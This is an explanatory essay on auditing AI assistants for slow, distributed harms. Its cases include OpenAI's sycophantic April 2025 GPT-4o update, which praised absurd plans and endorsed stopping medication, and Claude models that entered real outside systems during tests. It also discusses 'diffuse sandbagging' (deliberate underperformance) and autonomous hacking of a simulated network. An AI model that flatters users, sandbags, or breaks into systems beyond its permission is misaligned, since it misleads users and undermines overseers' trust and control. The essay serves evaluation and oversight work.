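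The change in the model's behaviour is much easier to detect than its effect on people. Using the formula for comparing two groups of drug users, staff would need about 3,800 replies from each version to detect the rise from 10% to 12%. Software can generate and grade that many quickly if somebody thinks to write the prompts. To detect the lost friendships, researchers would have to follow about 31,000 users of each version for a year. ChatGPT has more than enough users for such a trial, but a short A/B test that counts ratings and visits would not measure friendships.

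### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data.

During this stage of training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

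Changes that look harmless can do this in combination. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.5, but users rate them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Two changes to a model's training reward might each shift 20% of the weight to users' ratings. Each change would pass if tested alone, because the frank reply would still score higher than the flattering one. With both changes in place, the flattering reply would score higher, and training would then strengthen flattery.

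The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answer. Someone who asks whether their business idea is brilliant is biased toward a reply that agrees.

The update's results on fixed prompts generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's launch checks measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but several were more concerned about its tone and style.

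OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the numbers, and it launched the model. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check, and argues that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Holmstrom and Milgrom described the same problem in employees, who focus on the tasks that are measured. Lambert also rejects the suspicion, common among people he respects, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose.

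The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does now. Lambert notes that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates and most turn out fine, one more vague warning is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI did not publish how often such false alarms happen. But short of cancelling the launch, it could have asked the testers what bothered them and written a few thousand prompts to test for it.

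The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached everyone by Friday. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT praised a business plan to sell excrement on a stick, endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication, and, after an hour's conversation with another user, began insisting he was a messenger from God. A test of single replies would probably not have revealed that last behavior. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

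### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, offer some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle changes.

The system card for GPT-5, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, includes a sycophancy score, where lower is better. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. That October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

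There is less evidence that behaviour can now block a launch. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend, and this description doesn't establish that flattery alone would stop a release. The overview also reports better resistance over long interactions to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This shows that OpenAI tests long interactions, at least those in which the user is attacking the model.

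All these figures come from OpenAI. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. The GPT-5 scores provide some of the missing detail, but not outside verification.

### The same change over two years

The April update was easy to notice because it was abrupt. Anyone who used ChatGPT on Thursday and again on Saturday could compare the two versions, and the worst replies were absurd enough to share.

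A slower change could have reached the same point without that weekend. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Suppose that ten updates over two years each raised the share of replies with unjustified praise by 2 percentage points, from 10% to 30% in total. A company that blocks an update only if the rate rises more than 5 points above the previous version would approve all ten. If it instead compared each update with the version before the first one, it would block the third, which would bring the rate to 16%. As with a series of small mergers, the result depends on whether the reviewer resets the baseline after each step.

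A rollback would also be less useful. Restoring the ninth update would lower the rate only from 30% to 28%, and the last good version would be two years old. Users might not ask for a rollback, since many would have grown used to the praise and newer users would never have known anything else.

There is no proof that such a drift has happened, but the GPT-5 figures suggest that substantial sycophancy can persist without an outcry. The GPT-4o version that scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 dated from after the rollback, and people had been using it for months. Georgetown's brief reports a similar warning from AI experts that models may learn more skilful flattery that is harder to detect.

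### Counting what evaluations cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined reporting across the industry, using 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, offensive or sensitive content, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a description full enough to interpret the result. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

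The comparison exaggerates the difference because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers that evaluated models on these subjects, whereas a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it left out. The change over time is more informative. The average score for release reports fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. Some quarters contain only a few models, so the exact path means little, but the regression analysis also found a significant fall in reporting of environmental costs after 2023.

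Developers can measure their own electricity use much more easily than a change in users' opinions, so the difficulty of measuring can't explain that fall. One of the ten interviewees said that companies run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content received the most consistent coverage. Interviewees said it was easier to define and measure than the other subjects, and that companies feared for their reputations.

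Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how a model is used. That is a reasonable limit for a study of general-purpose models, but it means that one of the largest counts of social-impact testing excludes tests of slow influence.

Older papers give a rough idea of how much research looks at users. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers, nearly all published by August 2023. Of these measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the user's interaction with it (a measure could fall into more than one category). But 81 of the 201 interaction measures were about trust, which can rise even while the model misleads the user.

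*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks (standard test sets) with the risks in the EU's code of practice. An AI model sorted the questions, after the researchers had checked its judgement against experts' on a sample of 597. By their count, 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, 1.7% on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 0.8% on cyberattacks, and 0.4% on loss of human control.

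The manipulation total overstates how much AI evaluations test for influence, because it includes 104,640 questions on false statements and 56,249 on bias. Most of the questions on false statements come from a general-knowledge exam, where any wrong answer counts as a false statement. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Severe discrete risks get even less coverage, with 31 questions on cyberattacks, 17 on weapons and none on evading human oversight. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and they don't support the idea that testing for catastrophes has displaced testing for subtler harms. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, and they acknowledge that developers commission more specialised and often confidential evaluations, where most testing for dangerous capabilities takes place.

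Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) chose the tests for *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* with the EU code in mind. They put 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks to 18 models from nine companies. They reworded each question in several ways, placed it in a simulated work setting with an invented conversation history, and scored the answers from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Seven of the nine companies scored lower on manipulation than on any of the other three risks. Anthropic, for example, scored 59.8 on manipulation and 85.7 on weapons, and Google scored 37.4 and 60.9.

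The scores do not establish that models are more dangerous as manipulators than as weapons advisers, because they come from different questions and the manipulation questions may be harder. The manipulation questions were also the least reliable. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered questions still tested the original harm, and the share was lowest for manipulation. The test measures what a model writes, not whether the text changes anyone's beliefs. Only 10 of the 21 people who tried the project's website said they clearly understood what the scores do not represent.

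### Twelve attacks on a simulated company

Testing for cyberattacks has become far more realistic than any of this. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in.

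EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

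Twelve runs are enough for a firm conclusion because the outcome is so clear. A model with a 70% success rate would have only a 1.4% chance of succeeding in all twelve. By comparison, researchers would need hundreds of thousands of people to detect how a slightly slanted assistant affects votes. The institute was also able to run an older model on the same network as a baseline.

The result doesn't show what a member of the public could do to a real company with the released product, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But the institute can restore the safeguards, add defenders, correct the error and test again.

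The test also fits the decision it is meant to inform. OpenAI defines Critical cyber capability partly as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. A successful run comes close to demonstrating this directly. By contrast, no agreed test result would show that a model has shifted users' beliefs too far.

### The argument about trajectories

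Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety work gives priority to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents, and so underestimates harms that depend on a history of use. They call this trajectory neglect. In their main example, a user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible. But over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and repeats them, until the user finds it harder to consider others.

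Diffuse harms are hard to see for three reasons. The first is salience. Someone can copy a dangerous answer and show it to a journalist, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves nothing comparable to show. The second is attribution. If a user becomes lonelier, the assistant may have contributed, or the user may have turned to it because of loneliness. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a clear target, but researchers studying people have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time.

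OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch supports much of this. The safety tests that could block the launch were mostly about malicious users. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Li and colleagues predict this kind of gap, arguing that a concern which needs long observation may be hard to fit into the same workflow as a failure with a clear record.

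The evidence for neglect across the whole field is weaker. The paper is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how much money or staff time goes to each kind of risk or estimate how much harm repeated use does. Without that estimate, nobody can say that safety work underestimates the harm. Li and colleagues correctly write that low visibility doesn't establish low significance, but high significance still has to be shown. The fall in environmental reporting also suggests a cause beyond the three they give, since a company may be able to measure a harm but prefer not to publish the result.

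The paper makes a much stronger case for a narrower claim, that an evaluator who finds no unacceptable reply in a sample shouldn't conclude that the model is safe for sustained use. In the quarrel example, the update passes any check of single replies but still causes 500,000 people to lose a friend.

Li and colleagues don't rank these risks above existential ones or assume that repeated use is harmful, and they cite research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. They describe a possible spiral in which flattery encourages people to disclose more and the assistant exploits what it learns, but they say no study has established the whole sequence. Of the longer trials they discuss, one found that three weeks with a sycophantic AI affected people's satisfaction with real-world social interactions, while a four-week trial found no significant effect from the kinds of chatbot use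 it assigned.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had earlier distinguished two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover, caused by a very powerful system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken political and economic institutions until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse.

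Unlike the risk in the quarrel example, Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk builds up across a society, and many of its parts could be quite legible, such as cyberattacks or a surveillance scandal. An overseer might investigate each part correctly and still miss the combined effect. A slow change in one user's judgement may produce no incident to investigate, and most such changes would never threaten a society. Studying users' conversation histories would help detect these individual changes but do little to detect accumulative risk, which requires somebody to track how well institutions continue to function.

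### Tests that do look for influence

Some developers already treat influence as a risk to measure. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the framework it uses to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier.

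In March 2026 Google DeepMind published studies of AI manipulation in public policy, finance and health, with about 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. When the researchers told a model to manipulate, it could change what people believed and did. But how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. This is a problem for tests that only count suspicious outputs, because a model with fewer manipulative replies might still have more effect. The studies measured influence within an experiment, so they provide weaker evidence about an assistant that people use for years and that nobody has told to manipulate.

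SYCON-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a model holds its position under repeated pressure in a conversation. It records how many turns the model takes to give in and how often it changes its position. Across 17 models, larger ones and those trained to reason resisted better, while training that makes models more helpful and agreeable tended to make them give in sooner. The test takes little effort to repeat on every update, but its pressure is scripted, and a real user who wants reassurance may not push at all.

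*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), an open platform for such evaluations, warns that tests of a single reply may not predict how a model behaves over a conversation. The evidence it cites concerns task performance, so the warning is reasonable but not yet demonstrated for effects on people. The platform lets outside experts help define what to measure, which requires judgments such as when an effort to keep a user talking becomes manipulative.

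All these tests are less representative when a model remembers its users. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) points out that auditors usually examine a model with no memory of the user, whereas users increasingly talk to one that adapts to them. Two people can also read the same reply differently, and one person's view of it can change over time. Cha therefore wants users to have ongoing ways to report harm. This would help with replies that hurt or offend, which are the harms Cha has in mind, but less with flattery, because people who enjoy it have no reason to report it. Users in OpenAI's April 2025 A/B test, for example, could have objected to the model, but they seemed to like it.

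### A defence of present priorities

A developer might answer that it is right to concentrate on hacking and weapons because these dangers are growing quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, but its successors did in every run they completed. No model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026. After the December result, Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A successful attack on a hospital or a power grid can do severe damage within hours, so a company can't wait for the harm before correcting the model. The tests also lead to a decision, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

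This is a good argument for putting cyber tests first when specialists are scarce. It also justifies some reluctance to delay every release for a year-long user trial. Li and colleagues accept that long studies are costly and may hold up useful products. They suggest scaling the evidence required to the product's use, so that a tool for a single task would need much less than an assistant that gives continuing personal advice.

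But the argument doesn't justify leaving out tests that take little effort. An inspector who spends 50 hours on a diffuse inquiry gives up ten discrete cases, whereas a developer that runs 3,800 prompts about quarrels uses some computing time and perhaps a week of somebody's work. The people who write such prompts are rarely the ones who test for bioweapons. The missing test for sycophancy in GPT-4o was also easy to add, and by August 2025 OpenAI was publishing a sycophancy score.

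The defence also assumes that developers are handling the severe risks well. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

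Jurkovic and colleagues' own review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much fuller access to the company's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI that automates AI research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

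Even a completed break-in can go unnoticed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. It found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across the set in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

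A break-in is a legible harm and easy to prove, yet evidence of this one went unnoticed in the company's own files for about seven months. The wider search was possible because Anthropic knew what an unauthorised connection looks like in a transcript, such as a public web address. Anyone searching for slow influence would have no such sign to look for.

Diffuse harm can also occur within the catastrophic risks that developers track. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately works below its ability across many tasks. If a model did slightly worse work on a thousand pieces of safety research, each result might look like an ordinary mistake. An evaluator who checked those results one at a time would face the same difficulty as one who checked single replies for flattery. Judging by its contents page, the report spends at most about a page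 on its argument about this danger, after about six pages on other reversible threats from models that Anthropic uses internally. However, a section's length is a poor guide to the care behind it, and earlier parts of the report may cover some of the argument.

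## Designing an AI audit for slow and distributed harm

Anyone auditing an AI assistant for slow influence has to decide what would count as evidence before opening the logs. Take the update that made an assistant endorse one-sided accounts of quarrels more often, and suppose one conversation in ten is about a quarrel. The old version endorsed the user's account in 10% of those conversations, or 1.0% of all conversations. The new version does so in 12%, or 1.2% of all conversations.

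### The harm and its marker

The audit starts with a harmful outcome and a list of the people who could suffer it. "Damage to relationships" is too vague to measure, but researchers can ask people whether they have lost a close friend in the past year. The friends are also at risk. They may never have used the assistant, so they have no reason to complain about it, and a survey of its users won't reach them.

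Li and colleagues point out that advice is often meant to change what people do, so a change is not a harm in itself, and some friendships are worth ending. An auditor can allow for this by asking people who lost a friend whether they regret it, but regret can't be the only test. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Some users had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and most of them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret.

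A friendship ends outside the conversation, so the auditor also needs a marker in the text that a grader can score and that could plausibly lead to the outcome. Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty, since a transcript seldom shows what users value or what they do next. They therefore graded each conversation for its potential to do harm in three ways: distorting the user's picture of reality, making moral judgments on the user's behalf, or taking over decisions that depend on the user's values. Each had a written scale from none to severe. On the scale for distorting reality, for example, letting a wrong statistic pass was mild and confirming a delusion was severe.

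A small, cheap model first screened out conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model graded the rest. It rated 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for distorting reality. In 0.048%, the text contained signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because people may never return to tell the assistant how things turned out.

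More than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a grader could call every moderate case severe and still meet it. An auditor tracking one level needs to know how often the grader gets that level right.

For the quarrels, auditors could count agreement as harmful when the assistant takes the user's side without mentioning that it has heard only one account. Two people should separately grade a few hundred conversations before software grades the rest. If the two graders often disagree, the definition needs more work.

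### The reference version and the sample

An auditor can't interpret a rate of 1.2% without something to compare it with. The choice of comparison mattered a great deal in the case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) used records of his patients' deaths to work out when routine monitoring would have raised an alarm. Depending on the data source and the comparison used, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, and most of his victims died between those years.

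The auditor should therefore choose the reference version before seeing any results, and the company should keep that version usable. Somebody also has to save a sample of conversations. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how their markers had changed over the previous year, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. They had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer but which may contain problems more often than ordinary conversations do.

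The size of the sample follows from the smallest change worth detecting. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, the formula for comparing two groups of drug users gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.012 × 0.988) / 0.002² ≈ 42,600

conversations from each version, with the same 5% limit on false alarms and 80% chance of detection as before.

With only 1,000 conversations from each version, the auditor would expect ten cases of harmful agreement from the old one and twelve from the new one. The standard error of the difference is 0.47 percentage points, more than twice the expected difference, so the auditor would have about a 7% chance of detecting the rise. Even if the auditor found ten cases in each sample, the rate could have nearly doubled, because the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −0.9 to +0.9 percentage points.

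The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, but someone who likes reassurance will tend to get it repeatedly. If the sample contains m conversations from each user, and ρ is the correlation between one user's conversations, the auditor has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each version requires about 81,000 conversations from 8,100 people. Taking one conversation per user keeps the requirement at 42,600 conversations, but the auditor then needs 42,600 users.

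Most of those conversations have nothing to do with quarrels, so the auditor can save a lot of grading by picking out the relevant ones first. Among quarrels alone, the rise is from 10% to 12%, and detecting it takes about 3,800 conversations from each version. The cheap model would have to screen 38,000 per version to find them, but the expensive one would grade only a tenth of those. In the Claude study, screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, which is good enough for a comparison as long as it loses the same share from both versions.

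### Monitoring for drift

Suppose instead that the company adjusts the assistant every week, and each update raises the rate of harmful agreement by 0.02 percentage points. After 50 weeks, the rate has doubled from 1.0% to 2.0%. A company that compares each version only with the last one, and allows a rise of 0.1 percentage points, would approve every version even if it could measure the rates perfectly.

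With real samples, this gate would do more harm than good. If the company grades 5,000 conversations from each version, the measured difference between two consecutive versions has a standard error of 0.2 points. That difference would exceed 0.1 points about 31% of the time without drift and about 34% of the time with it, so staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

A CUSUM chart compares every week with the same fixed baseline and keeps a running total. Each week the auditor grades 5,000 conversations, one per user, and expresses the measured rate pₜ in standard deviations from the baseline:

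zₜ = (pₜ − 0.010) / σ, where σ = √(0.010 × 0.990 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0014.

The running total starts at zero and changes by

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

The auditor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h, here set to 5. The allowance k is 0.5. Subtracting it each week stops ordinary ups and downs from accumulating, and keeping the total at zero or above prevents a run of good weeks from hiding a later decline.

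A drift of 0.02 points a week is about 0.14 standard deviations. The table shows the expected path, where each week's measured rate equals the true rate.

| Week | True rate | z | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08% | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1.16% | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1.20% | 1.42 | 3.46 |
| 11 | 1.22% | 1.56 | 4.53 |
| 12 | 1.24% | 1.71 | 5.73 |
| 22 | 1.44% | 3.13 | 25.61 |

The CUSUM passes its limit in week 12. A simpler test, which raises an alarm when a week is three standard deviations from the fixed baseline, would signal in week 22. In practice, chance variation brings both alarms forward and narrows the gap, since one unlucky week can set off the simpler test. The CUSUM has about an even chance of signalling by week 11, and the simpler test by week 14. Most of the benefit over the company's gate therefore comes from fixing the baseline, and using the CUSUM brings the alarm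 forward by a few more weeks.

Those weeks can still matter. If the assistant has a million conversations a week, the drift produces about 15,600 extra cases of harmful agreement by week 12 and 276,000 by the end of the year.

According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, a CUSUM chart with these settings that watches for changes in both directions raises a false alarm once in 465 weeks on average. A chart that watches only for increases would do so once in about 930 weeks, or 18 years, compared with about 740 weeks for the simpler test. The simpler test catches sudden jumps faster, detecting a jump of three standard deviations in 2.0 weeks on average, against 2.6 for the CUSUM, so an auditor might as well run both.

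These figures assume that the auditor knows the baseline exactly. An estimate from 42,600 conversations has a standard error of about 0.05 points, a third of the weekly standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the total creeps upwards even when nothing has changed, and false alarms come about every 80 weeks instead of every 930. With half a million conversations, an estimate that is too low by one standard error would leave about 400 weeks between false alarms. The baseline sample should therefore be much larger than any later weekly sample, which is feasible if software does the grading.

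### Linking the marker to the outcome

A doubled marker matters only if harmful agreement causes people to lose friends, and the auditor needs an experiment to test whether it does. Some evidence supports the first step in that chain. Sharma and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues (2025) in which people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. The research could detect this effect without anyone having to lose a friend.

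A full trial would randomly give some users the current assistant and others a version that always mentions the missing side of the story, then ask both groups about their friendships a year later. As calculated earlier, that would take about 31,000 people in each group. An auditor could start with a smaller trial that measures users' willingness to make up on a 100-point scale. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 1,100 people in each group are enough to detect a 3-point difference. It can't establish that friendships end, but if it finds no difference, the full trial is harder to justify.

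*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of roughly this kind, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

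The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But that analysis held daily use constant, and the voice groups had spent more time with the chatbot, so it no longer compared purely random groups. The updated version found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, according to Li and colleagues. People who used the chatbot more did worse on several measures, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, and people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to the chatbot more.

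The trial doesn't rule out an effect. Participants averaged only about five minutes of use a day, and all of them used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare use with non-use. With about 330 people per mode, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for people's starting levels. An auditor can avoid some of the dispute by publishing, before the trial begins, which comparison is the main one and how it will be calculated.

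A result from one group may also not hold for another. In a study of adolescents that Li and colleagues cite, social media use was associated with higher well-being for some, lower well-being for others and little or no difference for the rest. The auditor studying the quarrelling users should therefore run the experiment on people similar to the assistant's users, have them use it in the same way, and repeat the experiment if the users or the way they use the assistant changes much.

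Once there is a credible estimate, the auditor can calculate the harm. If one harmful agreement in a hundred ended a friendship, the year's 276,000 extra cases would end about 2,800 friendships, a number that a company can weigh against other uses of its staff.

### Comparing assistants

The marker may rise for reasons unrelated to the company's updates, such as people quarrelling more in December or confiding more in chatbots generally. Britain's National Health Service has a similar problem when it looks for changes in what doctors prescribe. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* describes a tool that applies a CUSUM to each practice's prescribing relative to that of its peers, so that a change affecting everyone doesn't set off every alarm. A rise in harmful agreement across three companies' assistants at once probably has a shared cause, while a rise in only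 one is a reason to look first at that company's updates.

Sharma and colleagues could have used such a comparison. In the conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe signs became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Conversations on high-risk topics also became more common, but the rate rose within those topics too, so the mix of topics can't explain all of the increase. The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models. The increase could also reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more willing to disclose their troubles. The researchers published their grading instructions, which other companies could use to grade their own assistants' conversations from the same months.

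Even when the same grader scores two assistants, a difference between them may come from their users. An auditor can check for this by also sending every assistant the same scripted quarrels. If one assistant agrees more often than the other in real conversations but not on the script, its users probably bring it different problems, or the script leaves out whatever makes it agree.

Some harms don't appear in any single conversation, so grading conversations one at a time will miss them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also more like one another. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) found that essays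 by different authors became more alike when they wrote with a model trained on human feedback. A model without that training did not have the same effect.

The marker for this kind of harm belongs to a set of texts. If s(i, j) is the similarity of texts i and j, the auditor calculates the average over all pairs of n texts:

average similarity = 2 / [n(n − 1)] × the sum of s(i, j) over all pairs.

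Five thousand essays make about 12.5 million pairs, but each essay appears in 4,999 of them, so the auditor should calculate the margin of error from a sample of 5,000 writers. The comparison should include pairs of writers who used different companies' assistants. If their essays are also more alike than unassisted ones, switching assistants won't restore the variety.

Whether similarity is harmful depends on the text. Everyone should get much the same advice about a gas leak, but it is probably a loss if all of a country's students make the same three arguments about a new law. As with friendships, the auditor has to define the adverse outcome before measuring similarity.

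### Deciding beforehand what an alarm will trigger

An alarm is a reason to investigate. In *Shipman's statistical legacy* (2004), Spiegelhalter and Best describe a feasibility study that applied CUSUM charts to deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. Twelve doctors' charts crossed the alarm limit, including Shipman's. The other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their death rates. At that rate, monitoring all of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have flagged about 300 innocent ones.

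Still, investigating twelve doctors is far easier than investigating a thousand. Evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British investigation of deaths in a hospital's neonatal unit, included an estimate that the chart would have drawn attention to Shipman's patients about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. This benefit was hypothetical because nobody collected doctors' death rates in a usable form at the time.

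Since 2007 a team at Imperial College London has used the method to run monthly charts on 122 diagnoses and procedures for every general hospital trust in England. The team assesses each alert before sending it to the hospital. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that these alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation of Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care.

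An AI company should write down how it will respond to each possible audit result before it is under pressure to meet a launch date. OpenAI had no such rule for responding to its testers' unease about GPT-4o. The rules for the quarrels might look like this.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The CUSUM passes 5 | Within a week, regrade the saved reference conversations and have people read 200 new cases |
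| The checks confirm a rise of at least 0.2 points | Block updates that raise the rate further, and look for the cause |
| A trial also links the marker to lost friendships | Bring the rate back to its reference level and tell users what happened |
| No alarm in a year | Publish the smallest rise that the audit could have detected |

The company can also try a mild remedy before the trial ends, such as instructing the assistant to ask how the other person sees the quarrel, but it should test that remedy too. Li and colleagues caution against making an assistant confrontational whenever a conversation becomes repetitive, because exposure to an opposing view doesn't always help.

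### How the audit can go wrong

A change in the grader can change the measured rate of harm even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful agreements and wrongly flags 0.2% of other conversations. If the true rate is 1.0%, the measured rate is 1.1% (0.9 × 1.0% + 0.2% × 99%). If a new version of the grader still catches 90% but wrongly flags 0.4%, the measured rate is 1.3%, and the auditor sees a rise of 0.2 points although the true rate has not changed.

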